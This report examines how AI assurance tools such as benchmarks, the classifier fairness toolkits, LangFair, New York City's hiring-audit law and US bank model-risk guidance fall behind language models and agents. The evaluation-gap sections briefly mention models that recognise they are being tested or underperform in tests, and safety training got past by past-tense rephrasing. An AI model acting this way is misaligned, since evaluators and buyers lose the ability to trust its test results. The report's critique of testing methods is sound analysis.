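# When AI testing tools fall behind the systems they are meant to assess

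## What AI assurance tools do and how they fall behind

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that lets someone other than the builder judge whether an AI system is safe, fair or fit for its use. The term comes from accountancy, where an auditor vouches for a company's books to people who cannot inspect them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements, and communicating the outcome. Its stated aim is "justified trust", or trust based on reliable evidence. An assurance tool is anything people use to produce that evidence, such as a software toolkit, a test suite, an audit procedure, a rule for how banks must check their models, or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models).

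Developers designed many of these tools for a particular kind of AI system. The systems have since changed more than once, but organisations have often kept the old tools because they still run and return a number. That number may no longer be meaningful, and users usually can't tell from the number alone.

### From a test result to a decision

Most people who want evidence about an AI system cannot look inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers, and a hospital or bank that buys the system is another example. The evidence comes from the developer, the organisation that uses the system, or a third-party firm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts about 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance services.

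Developers hold most of the relevant information, but they also gain most from a good result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors with access to non-public material. Companies have moved some way towards this. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Even an independent auditor with full access will produce weak evidence if the test method is obsolete. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of such access useful.

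Suppose a hospital wants software to draft discharge letters. The vendor reports that the language model inside the product answered 92% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. From this test result, the vendor claims that the model knows medicine and that the product will therefore write safe letters, and the hospital's board decides to buy it. This reasoning depends on three assumptions. The exam questions must be a fair sample of medical knowledge. A lack of medical knowledge must be the main cause of errors in discharge letters, which may well be false, since a medically correct letter can still describe the wrong patient. The product must also behave on the ward as the model did in the test.

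*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) analyses chains of this sort using measurement theorist Michael Kane's framework for breaking a proposed use of a score into a series of inferences and checking the evidence for each. Good evidence for an early step does not carry over to the next. The vendor may be right that the model knows medicine without having shown anything about letters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on tests like these.

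### Classifiers, language models and agents

A classifier sorts each case into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Lenders used statistics to score applicants long before 2000, and classifiers that learn from data spread through spam filters, advertising and hiring software in the 2000s and 2010s. Classifiers are fairly easy to test because an auditor can run a thousand past cases through one, count the errors and compare the results for different groups of people. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology still described a bias audit in these terms, as a check on input data and on "the outcome of a decision or classification".

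A language model learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Language models came into mass use after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They have no fixed list of possible outputs and can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has no obvious set of decisions to count. Here, "base model" means the language model alone, without the tools and software that surround it in a product. For example, GPT-4 is a model that has been used in the product ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model that has completed only its first stage of training.

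A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps. Developers began experimenting widely with scaffolds in 2023. An agent is a model and its scaffold acting over many steps with limited human direction. Agents came into wide use during 2025 with products such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. Bengio and colleagues, writing with evidence up to December 2025, reported that agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The half-hour figure is now well out of date. An auditor assessing an agent has to check what it did to files, accounts and websites as well as what it wrote.

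### Validity and the coverage gap

A test result is valid if it supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides validity into parts that are easier to check. Content validity is whether a test covers its whole subject or only the portion that is easy to measure. Predictive validity is whether scores forecast performance in real use. A further check is whether scores agree with related measures and stay independent of unrelated ones. A reasoning test that mostly tracks vocabulary would fail this check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it should measure.

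Many AI benchmarks were poorly designed from the start. *EvalSafetyGap* summarises a review by Bean and colleagues, who screened 46,114 research articles from 2018 to 2024 and examined 445 benchmark papers in detail. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that, in the same review, more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) distinguishes flaws in a benchmark's own method from the strain that rapid change in AI puts on it. The two problems compound, because nobody can tell when a benchmark has stopped measuring what it was meant to measure if that was never written down.

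A finding can also stop being valid when only the system's version changes. A randomised trial may show that access to an AI assistant caused people to work better, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this alone does not justify the same conclusion about other versions of the assistant.

The coverage gap consists of the properties and uses of a system that matter but that no valid test has examined. Sometimes no test exists. Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows people through months or years of chatbot use, for example, so the long-term effects on users' judgement are largely unmeasured. In other cases a test exists but no longer supports the conclusion drawn from it. Exam questions may have leaked into the text from which newer models learn, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. An outdated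 test is harder for a careful reader to notice than a missing one, because the file still contains a result.

### Five ways a tool falls behind

A tool may need data that the new system does not produce. Software for checking classifiers typically expects a table with one decision per person, but a chatbot produces paragraphs. Testers can fill the table by asking the chatbot yes-or-no questions, although this tests a use that may never occur.

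Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that the top models all get nearly everything right and the differences between their scores are not statistically meaningful. Researchers now have an index for saturation. Similarly, if a group of adults took a spelling test for eight-year-olds, a professional proofreader would get full marks, but so would everyone else. Saturation also hides progress, because a much stronger model next year will get the same score as this year's. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described models becoming too capable for the benchmarks of their hacking skills in July 2026.

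Another kind of failure is "abstraction error," Brundage and colleagues' term for treating a test of one component as if it showed how risky the whole deployed system is. A base model may do nothing worrying in a question-and-answer test, but the product may then give it a web browser, a customer's files and permission to send email, creating risks the test did not cover.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 models more commonly distinguished test settings from real use. A good score may then describe only how a model behaves in tests. A model can behave differently in tests without any motive to pass them, but its score is just as unreliable.

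Finally, a good test may not be required for a new system, because the law or guideline that requires it defines its scope in a way that doesn't cover the system. Bengio and colleagues point out that some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when people run them, instead of during training. A model can therefore become more capable without crossing the threshold for the rule to apply.

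### The "evaluation gap" in the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". It attributes the gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are supposed to measure, partly because multiple-choice formats let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, even sound benchmark scores are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Third, no test before release can anticipate every later failure. For example, researchers have got past safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

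In one study, researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals, so a buyer who compared only the scores would have seen no reason to prefer the originals. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Single studies like these show that a gap between benchmark scores and reliability exists in particular settings, but they are weaker evidence of how wide it is in general.

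Test scores often overstate how useful a system will be. In one case, an agent wrote working code that took people considerable effort to clean up before a real project could use it. Tests can also understate how dangerous a system is if the model underperforms in them or behaves better than it would elsewhere.

An evaluation gap is the difference between a system's test results and its real performance. A coverage gap is broader because it also includes whatever nobody tested. If a loan classifier is as accurate at the bank as it was on the test, it has no evaluation gap on accuracy, but it still has a coverage gap if nobody has checked how it treats older applicants. The term "evaluation gap" has become popular despite being narrower, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap needs closing promptly.

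### Why tests arrive late, and what an old pass is worth

Some delay is normal. Testers can guess how a future system will fail, but they cannot check their guesses until it exists. Once they have written a test, they need a period of real use to find out whether its scores predict anything. Formal approval takes longer still. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on cyber security in which certification took six months to a year on average. It also worries that certification, being static, would make it harder for firms to update their methods as best practice changes. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". If both estimates are roughly right, a certificate that took as long as those in cyber security could be out of date when it is issued. Legislation is even slower. Bengio and colleagues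 contrast the years it takes to pass a major law with AI capabilities that improve from month to month.

Old tests stay in use because rerunning one usually costs much less than designing and checking a new one, and because it allows a comparison with last year's models that a new test would not. Nobody has to be careless for this to happen, since each decision to rerun the old test can be sensible on its own.

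A pass from an outdated test can be worse than no result. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the systems submitted for approval are safe, and a test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. The probability that a system that passes is safe is then 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. If newer systems change so that the test also passes 90% of the unsafe ones, that probability falls to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. A board unaware of the change would still believe it was 90%, whereas without the test it would have assumed 50%, which is much closer to the correct figure.

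This harm depends on the board acting on the pass. If the board would have bought the system anyway, the old certificate changes little. There is also a fair case for keeping old tests in use. They still catch crude faults, so a fail can stay informative long after a pass no longer is.

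## Fairness toolkits built for classifiers, used on language models

A fairness toolkit is software that compares how a classifier treats different groups of people. Three of the best known date from 2018: AI Fairness 360 from IBM, Fairlearn from Microsoft, and Aequitas from the University of Chicago. Singapore's AI Verify bundled similar classical fairness tests. They all work on a table with one row per person, which suits a classifier but not the language models that employers have since begun giving job applications to.

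### What the toolkits need

Fairlearn's main function takes three columns of data: the classifier's prediction for each person, the true answer, and the person's group (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). In hiring, the prediction might be "interview" or "reject", the true answer whether the applicant could do the job, and the group the applicant's sex. The function then calculates the error rate, or another measure the user picks, for each group.

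AI Fairness 360 uses the same information, but the user also marks which outcome is favourable and which group has historically had the advantage. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, count more than 71 bias metrics in the package. Aequitas also takes a score between 0 and 1 for each person. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, had public agencies in mind. These agencies often rank people by score and act only on those at the top, for example by offering housing help to the people at highest risk of homelessness.

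The developers were fairly open about the toolkits' limits. Bellamy and colleagues wrote that unstructured data would need a new component, built alongside the one for tables. Weerts and colleagues say that Fairlearn mostly addresses two kinds of harm. An allocation harm occurs when a system gives one group fewer opportunities or resources, as when software picks Black patients for extra care less often than equally sick white patients. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group, as when image software makes more mistakes on women with darker skin. A table of predictions and labels can show both kinds of harm, but not a stereotyped sentence in a letter.

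### Three formulas and one hiring round

Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 if it selects the person), Y is the true label (1 if the person is qualified), and A is the person's group. The selection rate of group b, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), is the share of its members whom the classifier selects.

Statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

Impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

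Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Group a is the comparison group, usually the one with the historical advantage or the highest selection rate. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if both groups have the same selection rate among qualified people and the same selection rate among unqualified people. To measure departures from this, Fairlearn calculates the gap between groups in each rate and reports the larger gap.

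Suppose a classifier selects 50 of 100 applicants from group a and 35 of 100 from group b. The statistical parity difference is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, and the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. This ratio is below four-fifths (0.80), the benchmark for initial evidence of discrimination in US employment regulation. A court would still look for a causal link between the number and the alleged discrimination. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* states that the benchmark has no validity outside US federal employment law, although people often apply it elsewhere. Its legal basis is disputed even in hiring. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a federal memo of June 2026 arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination.

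Equalised odds also requires knowing which applicants are qualified. Suppose 60 applicants in group a are qualified, and the classifier selects 45 of them plus 5 of the 40 who are not. In group b, 40 are qualified, and it selects 30 of them plus 5 of the other 60. The totals are still 50 and 35. But a qualified applicant now has a 75% chance in either group, while an unqualified one has a 12.5% chance in group a and 8.3% in group b, a gap of about 4 points. The same hiring round fails the four-fifths benchmark and comes close to equalised odds. Which result to believe depends a lot on where the "qualified" labels came from. If they came from managers who underrated group b, a classifier that matches those labels repeats the managers' mistake.

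### Replacing the classifier with a writer

Suppose the employer replaces the classifier with a language model that reads each CV and writes a five-line summary. A recruiter reads the summaries and decides whom to interview.

| Term | With the classifier | With the model that writes summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ŷ, the decision | "Interview" or "reject" | No value: the output is a paragraph |
| Y, the true label | Whether the applicant could do the job | Still exists for the applicant, but there is no prediction to compare it with, and no single correct summary |
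| A, the group | Recorded on the application form | Unchanged, if the employer records it |
| Selection rate | Share of the group with Ŷ = 1 | No value until the recruiter decides |
| Chance of selection among the qualified and the unqualified | Counted from Ŷ and Y | No value |

The difference and the ratio can't be calculated because both of their terms are missing. For equalised odds, the group and the label are still available, but there are no predictions to compare across them.

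Putting the recruiter's decision in the empty column lets the formulas return numbers again, but those numbers measure the recruiter and the model together. Suppose the model leaves out a relevant qualification for 20 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men, and the recruiter, who also reads the full CVs, catches every omission. The impact ratio could easily be 1.00. If the recruiter then gets busy and stops opening the CVs, women would start losing interviews even though the model hasn't changed, and the employer would find out from next year's figures, if at all.

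A language model can harm people without affecting who gets an interview. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) distinguish allocational harms, which concern resources and opportunities, from representational harms, which concern how a system portrays or addresses a group. They count stereotyping, insults, and erasing a group's experience as representational harms. One example is a chatbot that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" to a user who mentions being an autistic dad. An allocation metric would miss this harm because the reply doesn't grant or deny anyone a resource or opportunity. Researchers have built other metrics for language models, which Gallegos and colleagues sort by whether they use the model's internal representations of words, the probabilities it assigns to words, or the text it writes. Outside auditors often have access only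 to the text.

### Is a fair language model impossible?

A missing column is a practical problem that someone might solve by inventing a substitute. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the sense of the established technical frameworks, even on a single nontrivial metric, and that better measurement would not change this. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2025. It addresses each framework separately, and some of its arguments are much better than others.

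Fairness through unawareness requires that a model never receive the sensitive attribute. A lender using a classifier can delete the "gender" column, but the text language models learn from is full of such attributes, and deleting them damages it. If a story explains that Alice found South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, it stops making sense without Portugal. Models can also guess people's age, location and gender from their Reddit profiles. These objections seem right for training data, but an employer can still strip names and pronouns from CVs before a language model reads them. This offers roughly the same protection as deleting a column did with classifiers, which was never much, since a postcode can stand in for race.

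The paper's argument about producers comes from research on search engines and recommender systems, where one kind of fairness is a fair share of exposure for the websites or businesses in the results. The criterion still applies when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because they may visit one. When someone asks how coffee beans are roasted, the answer draws on websites that may get no visitors, and the criterion would count that as fair because every site gets an equal share. This is a good objection to the criterion, but it has little bearing on hiring.

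The three formulas all measure group fairness, which has to be tested on a particular population. A court system that predicts reoffending can check its classifier on the people in its own area. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can perform fairly on every population it might be used on, and a general-purpose model is used on a great many. Such a model also has no settled list of uses or sensitive attributes. This is probably the paper's best argument, but it concerns the model in general. An employer that runs one model with one prompt on applicants for one kind of job does have a population and can test on it.

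The same reply works against several of the paper's other arguments. Individual fairness (similar people should get similar outputs) needs a measure of how similar two people are. Counterfactual fairness (the output should be the same if the person had belonged to another group) needs a causal account of what else would have been different about them. Both are hard to produce for a single task and look hopeless for all tasks at once. Fair representations remove sensitive information from the model's internal encoding of a person, but a medical assistant may need to know about a pregnancy that a lending assistant should ignore. Developers can avoid this conflict by using separate setups for medicine and lending.

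The last argument is that fairness does not compose, so two fair components can make an unfair system. Suppose one model summarises CVs and another ranks the summaries. Each may pass its own test, but the ranker may still mark down a phrase that the summariser uses more often for women. This argument does apply to a single employer with a single use, and it is a reason to test the whole pipeline. Anthis and colleagues also see some promise in adding a component to enforce fairness in a particular context.

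"Impossibility" is too strong a word for what Anthis and colleagues show about language models. Saleiro and colleagues summarise a proved result for classifiers that if groups differ in their share of true positives (qualified applicants, say) and the scores are calibrated, the two kinds of error rate cannot both be equal across groups. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their own analysis mathematically. They also leave open how far a real system could partly satisfy the metrics, which is what most buyers would want to know. Their paper argues convincingly against a certificate reading "this model is fair", but it gives an employer no reason to stop testing and recommends more tests tied to particular uses.

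### When the model does make a decision

The old formulas can still be applied to some uses of language models. If the employer has the model answer "interview" or "reject" for each CV, that answer is Ŷ, and an impact ratio of 0.70 means what it did before. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) say in *LangFair* that traditional fairness metrics may apply wherever a language model does classification, provided that the auditor can match each input to a group. Anthis and colleagues concede that language models can do such tasks, but reply that companies don't mainly use or advertise them as substitutes for classifiers. That reply is weak for hiring, because somebody has to decide who gets an interview, and a model that makes or recommends that decision is acting as a classifier.

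Researchers have tested language models this way since at least 2023. Anthis and colleagues describe one experiment that turned the rows of a data table into text and had a model predict the outcomes. Another checked whether a model gave the same yes-or-no advice to users who stated different genders. The second design resembles an older one from labour economics, in which researchers send employers matching CVs under different names and count the replies. Researchers using that design don't need to know who was truly qualified, because the CVs are otherwise the same.

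Auditing a language model still takes more work than auditing a classifier. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor has to run the same applicants through it several times to see how much the selection rate changes. Rewording the prompt can also change the rate, so the result applies only to the prompt tested. The audit also has to test a decision the product actually makes, not a yes-or-no answer added for the audit.

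### LangFair and tests on generated text

LangFair is a free toolkit that Bouchard and colleagues at CVS Health, an American healthcare company, published in January 2025. They object that most bias tests for language models send a fixed set of benchmark prompts to the base model and ignore the instructions that a real product adds. LangFair's users instead supply prompts from their own application. For the summary writer, these would be the employer's instructions together with real or realistic CVs. The software sends the prompts to the model, collects the responses and computes its metrics from the responses alone, so an auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals.

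The main new idea is counterfactual substitution. LangFair searches the prompts for words that name a protected group, makes copies with those words swapped (such as "she" for "he"), and collects a response to each version. Since the prompts are otherwise identical, a consistent difference between the responses is good evidence that the words caused it.

LangFair compares how positive or negative the two responses sound, or measures how similar their texts are. Other metrics don't use pairs. A separate classifier can rate each response for toxicity from 0 to 1, and stereotype metrics either count how often stereotyped words appear near group words or use another classifier. For recommendations, LangFair compares the lists that the swapped prompts produce. When the language model makes a discrete decision, LangFair computes the same differences and ratios used for classifiers.

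LangFair therefore gives the employer numbers for the empty column, but they are harder to interpret. Suppose the summaries of 100 CVs average 0.62 for positive tone with "he" and 0.55 with "she". There is no four-fifths benchmark for tone, so someone has to decide whether a gap of 0.07 matters. The tone score can also miss the most important differences, since a summary that leaves out an accounting qualification may sound just as warm as one that includes it. Text similarity might drop because of the omission, but it would also drop if the model only chose different words. The toxicity and stereotype scores come from other models, which also make mistakes.

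The search for group words has a more basic weakness. LangFair looks for explicit mentions, and by default it covers only gender and race or ethnicity. A first name, college or sorority on a CV can reveal these attributes without stating them. If the search finds no group words, LangFair's automatic mode treats the prompts as free of the attribute and skips the counterfactual tests. The report may then show no problem because the relevant test never ran. Users can add words to the list, but they have to think of the relevant ones themselves.

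LangFair also evaluates only the text. To learn whether biased summaries keep anyone from getting an interview, the employer would have to randomly give recruiters the original or swapped versions and compare whom they invite. That is slower and more expensive than running a Python package, which is probably why few employers will do it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The auditor must at least calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

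The law covers a language model only if the model issues "simplified output", which the city's rule defines as a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The rule excludes software that only translates or transcribes existing text, and does not mention written summaries. For the law to apply, the employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

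A language model that scores each CV out of ten is therefore covered if that score counts for more than any other factor. The tool that writes summaries probably isn't. It might be if its summaries ended with a label such as "strong match", but the auditor would then count the labels and could ignore the four lines above them. An employer could plausibly take a tool outside the law by removing the label and keeping the paragraph, and the recruiter might still make much the same decisions.

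For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This may not match how employers use the scores. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But an employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 50, and all 50 could be men. The audit would not detect this, because the required calculation doesn't distinguish applicants just above the median from those in the top 50.

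Pooling data can also hide bias. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows an audit to combine data from several employers, even if they are hiring for different types of position. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for accounting jobs, and the tool selects 40 Black and 60 white applicants. Another 100 of each apply for warehouse jobs, and it selects 60 Black and 40 white applicants. Within each job, the less favoured group has an impact ratio of 0.67. When the data are pooled, the tool has selected 100 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio is 1.00.

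*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reported in June on a Stanford study which found that AI hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Pooling results across jobs may be one reason, in which case auditing each job separately would expose the discrimination.

But splitting can create small groups, which give unstable ratios. In the city's sample audit, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. That avoids the noise but excludes those women from the audit.

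The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not let auditors guess applicants' race or sex from other information. This prevents errors from bad guesses, but many employers don't collect the real data. If there is too little history for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the agency requires only an explanation of where that data came from. To test a language model that scores CVs, an auditor could in principle use matched CVs, the best experimental design available, but a much weaker test would also comply.

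Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. "Passing" an audit therefore means little more than having had one, and even that requirement is hard to enforce. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the city's enforcement agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general. That could produce more audits, but the summary writer would still fall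 outside the definition.

Illinois has instead used its Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). This ban seems better suited to a model that writes paragraphs, because it depends less on scores and selection rates. But an employer who wants to show that the model's summaries comply still needs a way to measure them.

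## Bank model-validation guidance that leaves out generative AI

Banks were validating statistical models under official guidance long before New York began auditing hiring software. Model validation is an independent check that a quantitative model is sound and performs as intended. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, was the standard American text on it for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with guidance that covers a bank's credit scores but leaves out AI agents and generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content).

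### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes SR 11-7 as a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crash, and too few independent people had challenged the results.

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be expert opinion, but the output had to be quantitative. The agencies thought risk came mainly from errors in a model or from people using a sound model for the wrong job.

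Validators had to look for both. They would generally be staff who had not built or used the model and had no stake in the result. The agencies wanted banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate the models they bought as well as their own. They named evaluating conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as the three core activities of validation.

### Validating a credit score

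Suppose a bank has a model that uses a borrower's income, existing debts and missed payments to estimate the probability that they will default within a year.

To evaluate conceptual soundness, a validator reads the documentation, asks why the developers chose these variables and this period of past lending, and compares the design with published research. If the model predicted fewer defaults among people who had missed more payments, the validator would want an explanation before anyone used the model.

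Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff check whether the bank's products, customers or market have changed so much that the model needs to be adjusted or replaced. If the bank built the model for mortgages and now wants to use it for student credit cards, someone has to show that it works for students. Staff can also compare the model's estimates with those of another model.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what later happened. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank would expect about 300 defaults. If the borrowers defaulted independently of each other, chance would usually keep the count within about 35 of that, and 420 defaults would almost certainly mean the model was wrong about these borrowers. But a recession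 affects many borrowers at once, so the validator would also look at the economy. The discrepancy would still be clear, and if it exceeded the limit the bank had set in advance, SR 11-7 called for adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

All of this works because the bank can inspect the model, which does one job and changes only when the bank changes it. The bank also eventually learns whether each borrower repays.

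### Validating a language-model assistant

Now suppose the bank rents a language model from an outside company and builds an assistant for its loan officers. The assistant answers questions about bank policy, summarises loan files and drafts letters to customers.

Conceptual soundness is hard to evaluate because the vendor probably won't disclose the training data or the model's internals. Even with full access, the validator would find billions of numbers instead of a short list of variables to question. The bank can still examine what it built itself, such as the assistant's instructions and the policy documents it draws on. That review would reveal an outdated policy document, but probably not a tendency to misread unusual loan files.

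Monitoring is difficult because the vendor can change the model. If a new version arrived every two months, an annual review would examine only one version in six. The bank could rerun a fixed set of questions after each update, provided the vendor announced it. The assistant's uses are even harder to track. Extending a credit score to a new product normally takes a project and a budget, but a loan officer who has used the assistant only for summaries could simply ask it whether an applicant looks creditworthy. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to verify that any use beyond a model's original scope was valid, which in this case would mean reading what staff type.

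For outcomes analysis, the bank cannot check a summary against whether the borrower repaid. As with the CV summaries, there is no single correct text to compare it with, and the worst fault may be leaving something out, such as a tax debt. People have to grade the summaries, and they can disagree or miss the omission.

Suppose reviewers read 500 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors. They can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.6%, using 3/500, a standard approximation for zero failures. If the assistant writes 200,000 summaries a year, that still allows up to 1,200 serious errors. Lowering the limit to 0.06% would take about 5,000 summaries without a serious error, and the bank couldn't be sure that the result still held after the vendor's next update.

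Some uses are much easier to check. If the assistant only copies an applicant's income from a payslip into a form, there is a correct answer, and outcomes analysis works about as well as it does for a credit score.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, introduced the new guidance to national banks and withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models.

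The new definition of a model is close to the old one. The output must still be a quantitative estimate, but the method must now be "complex". The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

The guidance keeps the three validation activities in looser form. It no longer includes an annual review, and how often a bank validates a model now depends on the model and its use. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, validators may instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still expect banks to apply the principles to models they buy. In September the agencies also sought comments on proposed guidance about third-party risk in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed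 third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are still covered. For anything excluded, a bank's own risk management should guide the choice of controls.

The bank footnote excludes models based on their technology, whereas New York's hiring law defines its scope by a tool's output and how much an employer relies on it. The footnote appears to exclude even a language model that gives each loan applicant a probability of default, which is a quantitative estimate. Although lending laws would still apply, a bank could replace a credit score that the guidance covers with a language model that it doesn't, and make the same lending decisions.

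Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

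The agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The last firm evidence is from 9 July, when *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described it as "planned".

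### Examination questions and the state guide

Bank examiners began asking about AI even though federal model-risk guidance did not explain what a good answer would contain. On 12 June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were raising the subject in routine examinations. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) identified the regulators as the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and added that lawyers expected mortgage brokers to face similar questions. Examiners asked how banks used advanced models, limited them and monitored them, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

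State regulators were the first to publish a guide. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to its release on Targeted News Service. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. That figure is a share of the number of banks, and many of the largest are national banks supervised by the OCC.

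The state guide covers the generative systems that federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that states were making AI part of routine supervision and setting more concrete expectations for how firms document its use, manage its risks and protect consumers.

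### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

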